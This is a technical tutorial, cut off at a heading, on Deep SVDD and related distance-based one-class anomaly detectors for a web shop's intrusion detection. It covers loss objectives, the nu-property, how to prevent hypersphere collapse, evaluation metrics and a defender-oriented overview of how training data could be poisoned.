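# Deep SVDD and distance-to-centre anomaly detection: building the detector and judging whether its training data can be manipulated

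## One-class detection and who can influence its training data

Deep Support Vector Data Description (Deep SVDD) is a machine-learning method for detecting anomalies, or observations that depart from an expected pattern. A neural network learns to place ordinary samples close to one fixed point, and the further a new sample lands from that point, the more suspicious it is. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues introduced the method in *Deep One-Class Classification* (2018), building on older techniques that draw a boundary around examples of a single kind. Engineers use these one-class detectors to monitor machines for faults, payments for fraud and computer networks for intruders.

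A one-class detector learns what to accept from its training examples, so anyone who can influence those examples can influence the boundary. In security, the people with the most reason to try are those the detector should catch.

A company that runs an online shop wants to flag the few break-in attempts among the million requests its web server receives each day, nearly all of which come from customers looking at products. A customer's request is a normal sample and a break-in attempt is an anomaly. ("Normal" here means "not anomalous", not Gaussian.) Training a classifier on examples of both usually fails, as Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, because labelled anomalies often do not exist, and those that do rarely cover all the ways in which something can go wrong. The shop may have logs of last year's attacks, but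 the next attacker may exploit a flaw that nobody has yet found, and a classifier trained to separate the old attacks from customer requests cannot be relied on to flag the new one.

One-class training avoids the problem by modelling only the customers. It assumes that normal data fill a fairly small region of the space of possible inputs, while anomalies may appear anywhere outside it. The method does not depend on having known attacks, but they can still be useful, and the same review reports that even a few labelled anomalies can improve detection considerably.

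One-class detection depends on the training data being mostly normal, and researchers disagree about how clean the data must be. Perera, Oza and Patel (2021), in *One-Class Classification*, assume that every training sample is normal. They treat outlier detection, where normal and abnormal samples arrive mixed and unlabelled, as a separate problem whose solutions do not transfer directly. Ruff and colleagues argue in their review that entirely clean data is rare, that one-class training is usually justified only by most samples being normal, and that the two settings therefore call for much the same models. The review's position fits server logs better. The shop's log still contains probes of its server from last month, and no one is going to read thirty million lines to remove them. Anomalies in supposedly normal training data are called contamination, whether they got there by accident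 or by design.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector takes a vector x of numbers as input. For a web request, for example, these might be its length, its number of parameters and the share of its characters that are punctuation. Deep SVDD's network maps x to another vector, the embedding φ(x). The anomaly score is the squared distance between φ(x) and a centre c. The company chooses a threshold τ, and the detector raises an alarm for any request that scores above it.

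The false-positive rate is the share of normal samples that fall above the threshold. At a million requests a day, a rate of 1% means about 10,000 false alarms, too many for any security team to read. A large enough ball encloses every customer and so removes the false alarms, but it can also enclose the attackers. The usual procedure is therefore to fix a tolerable false-positive rate in advance and then make the boundary as tight as that rate allows.

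Tax and Duin (1999), who proposed the ancestor of Deep SVDD in *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors*, pointed out that normal samples are enough to estimate how many normal samples the detector will reject, but estimating how many anomalies it will accept requires assumptions about what anomalies look like. A company that has only customer traffic can therefore check its false-alarm rate precisely while knowing almost nothing about its missed anomalies, which are the errors that poisoning, the deliberate manipulation of training data, aims to cause.

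When test anomalies are available, researchers mostly report AUC, the area under the curve that plots detected anomalies against false positives as the threshold moves. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) gives a simpler, equivalent definition. Among all pairs of one anomaly and one normal sample, AUC is the fraction in which the anomaly has the higher score. This is the probability that a random anomaly outscores a random normal sample, so chance gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%.

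AUC is convenient for comparing methods because it needs no threshold, but for the same reason it is a poor guide to deployment. *F1-EV Score* (2023) points out that even a perfect AUC shows only that some threshold separates normal data from anomalies. The company still has to find that threshold from normal scores alone. A detector can also have a high AUC and be useless. Suppose every attack on the shop scores higher than 99% of customer requests and lower than the remaining 1%. The AUC is 99%, but any threshold low enough to catch an attack also sets off the 10,000 false alarms. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) raises the same concern, that AUC averages over all false-positive rates, although performance at low rates is what matters because anomalies are rare.

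An AUC is also hard to interpret without the number of anomalies in the test set, because a detector that guesses at random can score well when there are few. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports a simulation of such detectors, with 100 runs at each of a range of class ratios from 99:1 to 1:99. The average AUC was 50%, as expected, but the typical upward deviation reached about 25 points, enough for a lucky run to show 75%. A deviation of 25 points is expected when the test set holds a single anomaly, because a random score is equally likely to place that anomaly anywhere in the ranking. With 100 anomalies and 10,000 normal samples, the standard deviation of a guessing detector's AUC drops to about 3 points.

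### The centroid detector

The simplest distance-based detector has no network at all. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, describe it in two lines. The centre is the mean of the n training samples,

c = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ,

and a new sample x is anomalous if ‖x − c‖ > r, for some chosen radius r. In terms of the squared-distance score, the threshold τ is r². People have used this centroid detector for intrusion detection, wireless sensor networks and jet-engine vibration data.

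The mean is also the point with the smallest average squared distance to the data, so the centroid detector is closely related to Deep SVDD. The centroid detector keeps the samples fixed and finds the best centre, whereas the simpler Deep SVDD loss fixes the centre and trains the network to map the samples close to it.

The detector has two weaknesses on the shop's traffic. The first is that a feature with a wide range dominates the distance. If request lengths vary by thousands of characters and the number of quotation marks varies by three or four, the quotation marks barely affect it, although they may be a sign of an attack. Rescaling the features fixes this. The second weakness, the shape of the boundary, is harder to fix. If customers send short requests for product pages and long ones for searches, the mean falls between the two groups, where there may be no traffic. A sphere wide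 enough to include both groups also includes the gap between them, and an attacker's request that lands near the mean gets the lowest anomaly score of all.

Each training sample's influence on the centroid detector is also easy to see. Each of the n samples has weight 1/n in the mean, and a sample twice as far out shifts the centre twice as far. Kloft and Laskov derive bounds on how far an attacker can move the centre.

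### Kernel SVDD and the one-class SVM

Support Vector Data Description (SVDD), which Tax and Duin proposed in 1999 and developed further in *Support Vector Data Description* (2004), keeps the sphere but makes two changes. It looks for the smallest sphere that holds most of the data, and it looks for it in a transformed space where the data may be rounder. In the notation that later work prefers, the problem is to choose a radius R, a centre c and slack values ξᵢ so as to

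minimise R² + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to ‖ψ(xᵢ) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

Here ψ(x) is the transformed sample. The term R² penalises a large sphere; without it, the sphere could grow to contain every sample. The slack ξᵢ is zero for a sample inside the sphere, and for a sample outside, it is the amount by which the squared distance from the centre exceeds R². The penalty per unit of slack is 1/(νn), where ν is a setting between 0 and 1.

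ν is an upper limit on the share of training samples left outside the sphere, so the builder can use it to state in advance a guess about how much of the training data is contaminated. For example, with 10,000 training requests and ν = 0.05, νn is 500. Raising R² by a tiny amount δ adds δ to the first term of the objective and subtracts δ/500 from the penalty term for each request still outside. If more than 500 requests lie outside, enlarging the sphere lowers the total, so the best solution leaves no more than 500 outside.

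The SVDD centre is also a weighted average of the training samples, but samples strictly inside the sphere get weight zero. Only the support vectors, which lie on or outside the boundary, contribute, and none can weigh more than 1/(νn). At ν = 1 the cap is 1/n, so every sample must have exactly that weight, and SVDD has the same centre as the centroid detector. At ν = 0.05 a single support vector can weigh 1/500 in the example above, twenty times its weight in the plain mean. Slack makes SVDD less sensitive to stray outliers than a sphere that must enclose every sample, but it offers no obvious protection against someone who chooses where the outliers go.

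The transformation ψ never has to be computed. A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that takes two samples and returns the inner product of their transformed versions, which works as a measure of similarity. Expanding the squared distance from a new sample z to the centre leaves nothing but kernel values:

‖ψ(z) − c‖² = k(z, z) − 2 Σᵢ αᵢ k(z, xᵢ) + Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where the αᵢ are the weights of the training samples. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/s²), which is 1 for identical samples and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width s decides how fast. Tax and Duin illustrated its effect on 20 points from two overlapping or neighbouring clusters: a narrow width gave a boundary that followed the individual points and made most of them support vectors, and widening it produced fewer support vectors and a rounder outline. A width in between lets the shop's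 boundary wrap around short and long requests separately.

Training a kernel method uses the kernel values of all pairs of samples, so without approximations, time and memory grow at least with the square of n. One day of the shop's traffic has a million requests and hence 10¹² pairs, which take about 8 terabytes at 8 bytes each. Detection also takes a lot of time and memory, because the system must store the support vectors and compare each new request with all of them, and with ν = 0.05 there are at least 50,000. Kernel methods also tend to need carefully hand-built features to work on complex data. Deep SVDD replaces the kernel with a network that learns its own features, trains on small batches, and doesn't need to keep any training samples after training.

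*Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues, 2001) presents the one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM), which uses a flat boundary where SVDD uses a sphere. It finds the plane in the transformed space that separates most of the data from the origin by the widest margin, and it flags samples on the origin's side. The two methods give the same detector with a Gaussian kernel, because k(x, x) is always 1. Every transformed sample therefore lies on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin, and a plane and a ball can cut the same cap from that sphere. The equivalence holds for any kernel with constant k(x, x) and can fail for others.

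### Three levels of access

How much an attacker can do to these detectors depends on what they can access. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists six attacker capabilities in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, including control of training data, the model and source code. For a one-class detector, three levels of access cover most cases. In each case, the attacker wants the detector to accept chosen anomalies while still working normally for everyone else.

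**Append access** means that the attacker can add data that the defender later uses for training, but cannot change existing data. Kloft and Laskov take the term from file permissions. The shop's traffic changes with the seasons and with each site redesign, so the company retrains every week on recent requests. This gives append access to anyone on the internet who can send a request. Someone who sends 10,000 a day supplies about 1% of the training data, a fraction called the poison share (ε). If the company retrains only on requests that the current detector accepted, each poisoned request must score below the threshold, so the attacker has to move the boundary in small steps. Keeping the detector secret offers limited protection. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and the trained model, because eavesdropping on the same application yields roughly the same normal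 data.

**Write access** means that the attacker can insert, alter or delete records in the archive. A contractor with credentials for the shop's log database has it, and so does an intruder who has broken into the backup server. They can bypass the detector's filter, backdate entries and remove genuine requests that keep the boundary where it is. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) argues that injection is the more realistic attack because changing existing data requires a breach. That seems right for data scraped from the web but not for company logs, because administrators, backup services and monitoring vendors may all have write access to them.

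With either kind of access, an attacker does not need to control labels to poison a one-class detector, because training treats everything in the archive as normal. Poisoning a classifier may require control over the labels as well as the samples, and NIST counts limited label control as a separate constraint.

**Training control** means that the attacker runs the whole training process, including the data, code, network and final weights. This usually happens through outsourcing. *OCGEC* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) notes that the cost of training deep networks has pushed users towards third-party platforms, which gives attackers an opportunity. The shop might send its logs to a vendor and get back a finished detector. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) points out that the customer can still test the model's accuracy on data held back from the vendor. This check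 is weaker for a one-class detector, because a customer with only normal samples can confirm the false-positive rate and little else. Even a test set with known attacks would miss a backdoor, which is behaviour planted during training that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A company that downloads a pretrained network and trains only the last stage itself has also handed over part of this control.

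Poisoning at any of these levels happens before or during training and changes the detector. An attacker can also leave the detector unchanged and disguise the input, for instance by padding a malicious request with harmless parameters until it resembles a customer's. NIST calls this evasion, and Kloft and Laskov call it mimicry when the attacker imitates innocuous data. Evasion requires no influence over training, so clean logs don't prevent it and separate defences are needed. Backdoors involve both stages, because the attacker plants the behaviour in training and must later add the trigger to an input. They belong with poisoning because the trigger has no effect without the planted behaviour.

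## Writing the hypersphere objective

The loss that Deep SVDD minimises determines how strongly each training sample influences the network, which in turn affects how far poisoned data can shift the boundary. Ruff and colleagues (2018) give two losses. The one-class objective averages the squared distances of all training samples from the centre. The soft-boundary objective learns a radius and penalises only the samples outside it.

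### The one-class objective

The one-class objective is to choose the network's weights so as to

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖².

The first term is the mean squared distance between the n training embeddings and the centre c, which the builder fixes before training. The second term is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Wₗ is the weight matrix of layer l, ‖Wₗ‖² is the sum of its squared entries, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ruff and colleagues used λ = 10⁻⁶ in their main image experiments.

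In the same notation, the anomaly score is

s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖².

Some later work leaves out the square, including *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019), which extends Deep SVDD to use labelled anomalies. Both versions rank samples identically and so have the same AUC, but a threshold of 0.5 on the squared distance corresponds to about 0.71 on the plain distance. A threshold can therefore be copied unchanged between implementations only if both use the same version.

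Suppose the shop has only five training requests, and at some point in training their squared distances from the centre are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 4.0. They add up to 5.1, so the mean is 1.02, and the farthest request accounts for 78% of the total.

### Why one target point can produce a useful detector

The training data contains no labelled anomalies, so the objective cannot reward the network for separating attacks from customers. Ruff and colleagues argue that the network should learn to separate them anyway. To map many different samples close to one point, it has to extract what they have in common, and an anomaly that lacks those common factors should be mapped away from that point.

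A very small network shows how this works. Suppose each request has two features, A and B, which vary independently and both average 1 among customers. A has a standard deviation of 0.1, and B has a standard deviation of 1. The network computes a single number, w₁A + w₂B, and the centre is 1. Any weight on B adds B's variation to the output and moves customers away from the centre. Without weight decay, the best weight for each feature is proportional to its mean divided by its variance, which gives w₁ ≈ 0.98 and w₂ ≈ 0.01. The output therefore depends almost entirely on A, the feature that differs least between customers.

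The average customer then scores about 0.01. An attack with A = 0 and B = 1 scores 0.98, about a hundred times as much, and is easy to detect. An attack with A = 1 and B = 5 scores only 0.0009, less than the average customer, even though its B value is four standard deviations from the average.

The argument therefore offers hope but no guarantee. It works when anomalies break a pattern that is stable among normal samples, and it fails when they differ only in ways that the network has learned to ignore. In their survey, Perera and colleagues list two desirable properties of features for one-class detection: samples of the same class should lie close together, and samples of different classes should get distinct embeddings. The Deep SVDD objective measures only the first. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* suggests that the second might come from pretraining. Ruff and colleagues first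 train the network as part of an autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs samples, so the network starts out with a good deal of information about its inputs. Deep SVDD training then makes the embeddings more compact.

*On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues, 2025) identifies a term that the Deep SVDD objective lacks. The paper studies invertible networks that stretch or shrink volumes by the same factor everywhere, fitted by maximum likelihood so that the embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution around c. Their loss is the mean squared distance from c minus the logarithm of the volume factor. The logarithm is the missing term, and it penalises shrinking everything. If a Deep SVDD network halves the distance of every embedding from c, the first term of its objective falls by three quarters, but the order of the scores and the AUC do not change. A falling training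 loss is therefore weak evidence that the detector is getting better. In the extreme case, called hypersphere collapse, the network maps every input to c. Builders have to rule this out through their choice of centre and network.

### The soft-boundary objective

The soft-boundary objective carries the SVDD problem over to a network. It chooses a radius R as well as the weights, so as to

minimise R² + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ max(0, ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² − R²) + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖².

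The first two terms are the same as in kernel SVDD, with the slack ξᵢ written out as the amount, if any, by which a sample's squared distance from the centre exceeds R². The centre is fixed here, whereas kernel SVDD optimises it.

Setting R = 0 and ν = 1 in the formula above gives exactly the one-class Deep SVDD objective. Chang, Lee and Lin prove in *A Revisit to Support Vector Data Description* that a radius of zero is optimal for the kernel method when ν = 1, and the same holds for Deep SVDD. PyTorch-OOD's *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.svdd* implements the one-class objective as a penalty on points beyond a radius that the user should normally set to zero.

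For the soft-boundary version, Ruff and colleagues suggest subtracting the learned radius R from the score, so that samples outside the sphere get positive scores and samples inside get negative ones. But the score is a squared distance, so the correct quantity to subtract is R², which Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use in *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection*. If R² is 0.5, then R is about 0.71, and a program that subtracts R would give a negative score to a sample with a squared distance of 0.6, even though that sample lies outside the sphere.

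### How strongly each sample pulls on the network

Training changes the weights step by step in the direction that lowers the objective, which it finds from the gradient. By the chain rule, one sample's squared distance has the gradient

2 Jᵢᵀ (φ(xᵢ) − c)

with respect to the weights, where Jᵢ is the matrix of derivatives of the embedding φ(xᵢ) with respect to each weight. The vector φ(xᵢ) − c points from the centre to the embedding, and a training step goes against the gradient, so it moves the embedding back towards the centre. The length of this vector is the sample's distance from c. Jᵢ converts the pull on the embedding into changes in the weights, and it differs from sample to sample.

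Each sample's contribution to the full gradient is therefore

- one-class: (2/n) Jᵢᵀ (φ(xᵢ) − c), for every sample;
- soft-boundary: (2/(νn)) Jᵢᵀ (φ(xᵢ) − c) for a sample outside the sphere, and zero for a sample inside.

Under the one-class objective, the gradient of a sample's loss with respect to its embedding grows in proportion to the sample's distance from the centre, without limit. The five requests have distances of 0.32, 0.45, 0.55, 0.71 and 2.00. The farthest request contributes 78% of the loss but only about 50% of the summed gradient lengths, measured before Jᵢ is applied, so the other four still affect what the network learns.

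Under the soft-boundary objective, the closer requests may have no pull on the network. With ν = 0.3, the best radius for these five distances is R² = 0.5, as the next subsection shows. If a sample on the boundary counts as inside, only the far request pulls on the network, 1/ν ≈ 3.3 times as hard as under the one-class objective. The kernel SVDD centre weights samples in the same way.

*Support Vector Data Description for Radar Target Detection* (2026) contrasts the one-class objective, which pulls every sample toward the centre, with classical SVDD, which allows outliers to remain outside its sphere. The soft-boundary objective also allows this, but its gradients suggest that it is not necessarily safer for contaminated data. In kernel SVDD the transformation is fixed, so training cannot move an outlier closer to the other samples. A network can learn to bring the outlier in, and under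 the soft-boundary objective, training pulls only the samples outside the sphere inward. Outliers therefore affect the weights more than other samples do, which matters if an attacker can choose where to place them.

The factor 1/ν has less effect than its size suggests. *Unsupervised Deep One-Class Classification with Adaptive Threshold based on Training Dynamics* (2023) writes the loss of a single sample as νR² + max(0, ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² − R²), which is the same objective multiplied by ν. While the radius is fixed, 1/ν multiplies the penalty on every outside sample equally, so it only strengthens that penalty relative to weight decay. Ruff and colleagues also train with the Adam optimiser, which rescales its steps so that a constant factor on the whole gradient mostly cancels. The larger difference between the objectives is that this one does not penalise samples inside the sphere.

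This also makes training noisier. Ruff and colleagues use batches of 200 images and try ν = 0.01 and ν = 0.1. If 1% of the samples lie outside the sphere, a batch contains two of them on average, but about one batch in seven contains none, so its only gradient comes from weight decay. This may partly explain why *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* found hinge losses, which are zero on one side of a boundary, difficult to optimise.

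### The ν-property

As in kernel SVDD, at most a fraction ν of the training samples can lie outside the sphere. Ruff and colleagues prove this for the soft-boundary objective, and also prove that at least a fraction ν lies on or outside the sphere. They call these two limits the ν-property. The proof is short and follows from how the objective changes with the radius.

Hold the weights fixed, so that the squared distances dᵢ = ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² are constants and weight decay is too. Write t for R². What remains is

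F(t) = t + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ max(0, dᵢ − t).

Let k be the number of samples with dᵢ > t, which lie outside the sphere, and m the number with dᵢ ≥ t, which lie on or outside it. Raising t slightly increases the first term at rate 1 and reduces the penalty of each of the k outside samples, so F changes at the rate 1 − k/(νn). When t falls, the samples on the boundary start to count as well, and the slope on that side is 1 − m/(νn). At the best t, neither move can lower F. The slope to the right must be at least zero and the slope to the left at most zero, which means that

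k ≤ νn ≤ m.

Dividing by n gives the ν-property. If the best t is zero, t cannot decrease, but every sample then has dᵢ ≥ t, so m = n and the inequality still holds. F is convex in t, as Chang and colleagues point out for the kernel version, so any local minimum is global.

For the five requests with ν = 0.3, νn is 1.5. The slope of F changes each time t passes one of the squared distances:

| Range of R² | Samples outside | Slope of F |
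|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 5 | −2.33 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 4 | −1.67 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 3 | −1.00 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 2 | −0.33 |
| 0.5 to 4.0 | 1 | +0.33 |
| above 4.0 | 0 | +1.00 |

F falls until R² reaches 0.5 and rises afterwards, so the best value is R² = 0.5. At that value, one of the five samples (20%) is outside the sphere and two (40%) are on or outside it, so ν = 30% lies between the two fractions.

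The best radius is not always unique. With ν = 0.4, νn is 2 and the slope between 0.3 and 0.5 is zero, so any R² in that range is equally good. If νn is less than 1, the sphere must enclose every training sample, so a single outlier sets the radius. At ν = 0.1 in this example, R² would be 4.0.

With ν = 0.3, moving the far request from 4.0 to 4,000 would leave R² at 0.5, because the radius depends on how many samples lie beyond it, not on how far away they are. The penalty does depend on their distance. At the best radius, F equals the average of the largest squared distances, taken over a share ν of the samples. Here that share is one and a half samples, so the average is (4.0 + ½ × 0.5)/1.5 = 2.83, the same as 0.5 + 3.5/1.5 from the formula for F. *Novelty detection on path space* (2025) reviews a similar result for one-class SVMs, using the finance term for such an average of the worst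 cases, conditional value-at-risk. Soft-boundary training can therefore be understood as reducing the average squared distance of the farthest share ν of the training samples, whatever those samples are.

### Alternating between weights and radius

The weights and the radius R usually have very different scales, so a single learning rate can be inefficient for both. Ruff and colleagues therefore alternate between them. They train the weights for five epochs (passes through the training data) with R fixed, then fix the weights, compute the training samples' distances to the centre, search for the best R, and repeat. The one-class objective has no radius, so ordinary training of the weights is enough. Their released code, *deep svdd*, has separate switches for the loss and for alternation. Setting the loss switch, "hard_margin", to 1 selects the one-class objective.

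Finding R amounts to finding a quantile. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) computes R at every iteration as the 1 − ν quantile of the distances. Library quantile functions often interpolate between neighbouring samples, which can break the ν-property by one sample. In the five-request example, the default method in the Python library NumPy gives R² ≈ 0.456, which leaves two samples outside although ν allows only one. The error is small in a larger set. With 128 samples and ν = 0.1, interpolation leaves 13 outside instead of 12.

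Yi's *Tensorflow Implementation of Deep SVDD* uses this quantile to update R on each batch, but only after ten warm-up epochs. Its example script for handwritten digits selects the soft-boundary objective and trains for only ten epochs, so R never changes from its initial value. Anyone who adapts such code should log R and the share of samples outside the sphere during training.

Yang and colleagues criticise the whole procedure as heuristic because it sets the centre to an average and the radius to a quantile instead of learning both together with the weights. This is a fair criticism of the centre, which the builder never optimises, but a weaker one of the radius, because the right quantile is an exact solution for given weights. Their method reaches higher AUCs than Deep SVDD on all six of their benchmarks, but it also trains on labelled anomalies, so the comparison cannot show how much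 the radius step lowers Deep SVDD's AUC.

Alternation also exposes the main limit of the ν-property. The proof treats the weights as fixed, so the property holds for the training samples just after a radius step, but the next round of weight training can change both how many samples lie outside and which ones. Suppose this round moves the far request from 4.0 to 0.4 and leaves the other four in place. (In a real network they would move too, because all samples share the same weights.) The squared distances are now 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the next radius step gives R² = 0.4. One of five samples is outside and two of five are on or outside the boundary, as before, but the request outside is now the one that used to be on the boundary. If the far request was an attack and the others came from customers, the detector now accepts the attack and rejects a customer's request.

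Setting ν to the expected share of contamination therefore doesn't ensure that the contaminated samples fall outside the sphere. If the shop trains on 10,000 requests, 500 of them attacks, and sets ν to 0.05, the ν-property holds for a sphere that excludes the 500 attacks, but also for one that encloses them all and excludes 500 unusual but legitimate customer requests. A collapsed network also satisfies the property, because its radius is zero and every sample lies on the boundary.

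## Choosing the centre and the network to prevent collapse

A network that outputs c for every input gives every sample a squared distance of zero. With R = 0, the data terms of both Deep SVDD objectives are then zero, which is their minimum. The detector is useless because an attack on the shop gets the same score as a customer's request, so the AUC is 50%, counting ties as half. Ruff and colleagues prove three propositions about design choices that allow this solution, called hypersphere collapse.

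### A centre that zero weights can reach

The first proposition concerns a network whose weights are all zero, which gives the same output for every input. If the network has no biases and uses an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, that output is the zero vector. If c is also zero, every distance and the weight-decay penalty are zero, so no other network has a lower loss.

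Collapse is just as easy if training can move c. Suppose c always equals the mean of the current embeddings and the last layer is linear. Halving that layer's weights halves every embedding and their mean, so the mean squared distance falls by three quarters and the weight-decay penalty falls too. Repeated halving shrinks the distance towards zero. Kernel SVDD can safely optimise its centre because its transformation is fixed, but Deep SVDD has to fix the centre before training.

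Once c is fixed away from zero, an all-zero network has a loss of ‖c‖² instead of zero. Before Deep SVDD training starts, Ruff and colleagues pass some training data through the network and fix c at the mean of the embeddings. Other non-zero centres gave them similar results, but a centre near the initial outputs made training faster and more robust. The Python library PyOD also computes c from a first forward pass by default. Because c then depends on the initial weights, PyOD's documentation advises fixing the random seed for repeatable results, and the builder has to save c with the trained network.

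An average can have components near zero even when the individual embeddings do not, because positive and negative values cancel. If one component of c is zero, setting the weights into that output to zero matches it exactly, and the embedding loses that dimension but keeps the others. The 2018 paper gives no threshold for how close to zero is too close. DeepOD, another Python library, moves any component between −0.1 and 0.1 to −0.1 or 0.1, keeping its sign. In *Source code for deepod.models.tabular.dsad*, Xu credits a repository by Ruff as a partial source for a closely related detector in the library, so the rule may come from there.

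With the 32 outputs that Ruff and colleagues used for handwritten digits, the DeepOD rule makes ‖c‖² at least 0.32 if no component is exactly zero. The rule doesn't change exact zeros, and a final ReLU produces one if it outputs zero for every sample, so a linear last layer is safer. The rule's 0.1 threshold is also arbitrary, and a component of that size is practically zero if the initial embeddings vary by tens of units.

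### Biases and their substitutes

A bias is a constant that a layer adds whatever the input. According to the second proposition, a single layer with a bias is enough to allow collapse onto a fixed centre c. If that layer's weights are all zero, its output depends only on the bias. The bias and the later weights can then be chosen so that the network outputs c for every input, provided the later layers can produce c. If the bias is in the last layer, the network collapses when every weight is zero and the bias equals c. Weight decay favours this solution because the objective penalises weights but not biases.

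In the two-feature example from the previous section, the centre was 1, customers scored about 0.01 on average and the attack with A = 0 scored 0.98. Setting the bias to 1 and both weights to 0 makes the output 1 for every input. The loss then drops from 0.01 to 0, but the attack also scores 0.

The third proposition is that bounded activation functions can imitate a bias. The function tanh, for example, levels off at 1. Suppose the rescaled length of a request is never below 0.1. A tanh unit with a weight of 50 on length and zero on everything else then outputs more than 0.9999 for every request, and the next layer can use that output as a constant. Weight decay hardly discourages this, because at λ = 10⁻⁶ a weight of 50 adds only 0.00125 to the loss. A sigmoid unit can supply a constant even more easily, since it outputs 0.5 when all its weights are zero. ReLU's lower bound is zero, which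 can't serve as a bias. Ruff and colleagues therefore recommend functions that are unbounded or bounded only by zero. They used leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.1 instead of setting them to zero.

PyTorch-OOD's tutorial *Deep One-Class Learning* recommends leaving biases out of linear and convolutional layers. That doesn't remove every bias if the network uses batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to mean 0 and variance 1 within a batch. It then applies a learned scale and shift to each unit, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Normalization Layers* explains. The shift acts as a bias, since a unit with a scale of zero outputs its shift for every input. Subtracting the batch mean already cancels any ordinary bias in the layer before, so removing that bias but keeping the shift does nothing to prevent collapse.

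Ruff and colleagues used batch normalisation in their experiments but did not state in their paper whether they removed the shift. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.batchnorm* has an affine=False option that removes both the scale and the shift. Builders should use it here and check the setting in any implementation they copy.

The data can also introduce a bias, a case the three propositions do not cover. Suppose the shop describes each request by its shares of letters, digits, punctuation and other characters. The four shares always add up to 1, so a linear unit with equal weights on all four outputs the same constant for attacks and customer requests. The same happens with a group of yes/no columns where exactly one is "yes", such as one column per request method. The builder can drop one column from each such group, or subtract each column's training mean, which makes the constant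 zero.

### Recognising a collapsed network

The propositions prove that collapsed solutions exist under certain conditions, but not that training will find one or that a network following all the rules is safe. Experiments in *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* are relevant to both points. The paper fine-tuned ResNet-18, a standard pretrained image network, on several tasks, including CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. One class counted as normal and the other nine as anomalies. At a low learning rate, the mean AUC was 67.7% with biases and 67.9% without, so the biases did no visible harm.

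At higher learning rates, even the standard version without biases collapsed. Its AUC under the soft-boundary objective was 76% at the lowest of three rates and 58% at the highest, on a task where the anomalies were photographs cut into an 8 × 8 grid and shuffled. These figures overstate the method's performance because they come from the best epoch before collapse, which was chosen using validation anomalies that many builders do not have.

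The paper lists learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1 for the runs that collapsed, but in the results just quoted, the embedding network trained at a tenth of the listed rate. Collapse therefore occurred at a rate as low as 0.001, the usual default for the Adam optimiser. Ruff and colleagues started at 0.0001 and later dropped to 0.00001. ResNet-18 normally includes batch normalisation with learned shifts, which may have supplied the missing bias.

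A fully collapsed network has a training loss near zero, almost identical embeddings and an AUC near 50%. Of these signs, only the AUC distinguishes collapse from successful training. The loss can also be low because the network has shrunk every distance from c, and successful training also produces low variance among normal embeddings. Tests on normal data alone cannot reveal collapse, because if every score is the same, none exceeds the threshold and the false-positive rate is zero.

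The builder therefore needs some inputs that are not normal. Real attacks are best, but artificial inputs can also expose collapse. The shop could feed in random noise, or shuffle each column of its request table separately, so that every feature keeps its usual range but the combinations make no sense. If noise scores about the same as customers' requests, the network has probably collapsed. If only the shuffled requests score like customers' requests, the network may be ignoring how the features relate to one another. The builder can also log the variance of each embedding dimension during training to see whether the network is losing dimensions one at a time. A loss that settles at ‖c‖² is another warning, because a network that outputs zero for every input has that loss.

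### Penalties for noise and low variance

A builder who follows the rules, trains at a low learning rate and passes these checks may need no further protection against collapse. Several methods instead change the objective, mostly so that the network can have bias terms again.

*Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse* proposes two penalties, to be used one at a time. The noise regulariser adds a linear layer on top of the embedding, draws random yes/no labels for every sample at every step, and trains the network to predict them. This classification task is meant to keep embeddings apart. But the labels are unpredictable, with yes and no equally likely, so the lowest expected penalty is log 2 ≈ 0.69, which a network with constant embeddings can reach. On average, therefore, the penalty does not oppose collapse, and any protection must come from the random disturbance that the labels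 add to each training step.

The variance regulariser works more directly, by penalising a batch if the variance of its embeddings, averaged over dimensions, falls below a limit. The limit starts at 0.1 and shrinks tenfold every three epochs, so by the end of a 30-epoch run it is about 10⁻¹⁰, which allows almost complete collapse. In preliminary experiments, a constant limit prevented collapse at high learning rates, but it could severely hinder feature learning.

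The paper also adjusts the weight of either penalty during training so that the weighted penalty tends towards half the Deep SVDD loss. As that loss approaches zero, so does the weighted penalty, just when the network is closest to collapse. This may be why both regularised versions still collapsed at the higher learning rates.

The regularisers require little extra computation, but their average benefit is also small. In one test, the anomalies were photographs with thick strokes drawn on them at random. The AUC of the one-class objective rose from 70.2% to 78.8% with the noise regulariser and to 80.8% with the variance regulariser. On paintings altered in the same way, the noise regulariser raised the AUC only from 84.0% to 84.2%, and the variance regulariser lowered it to 78.5%.

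### Adding a decoder

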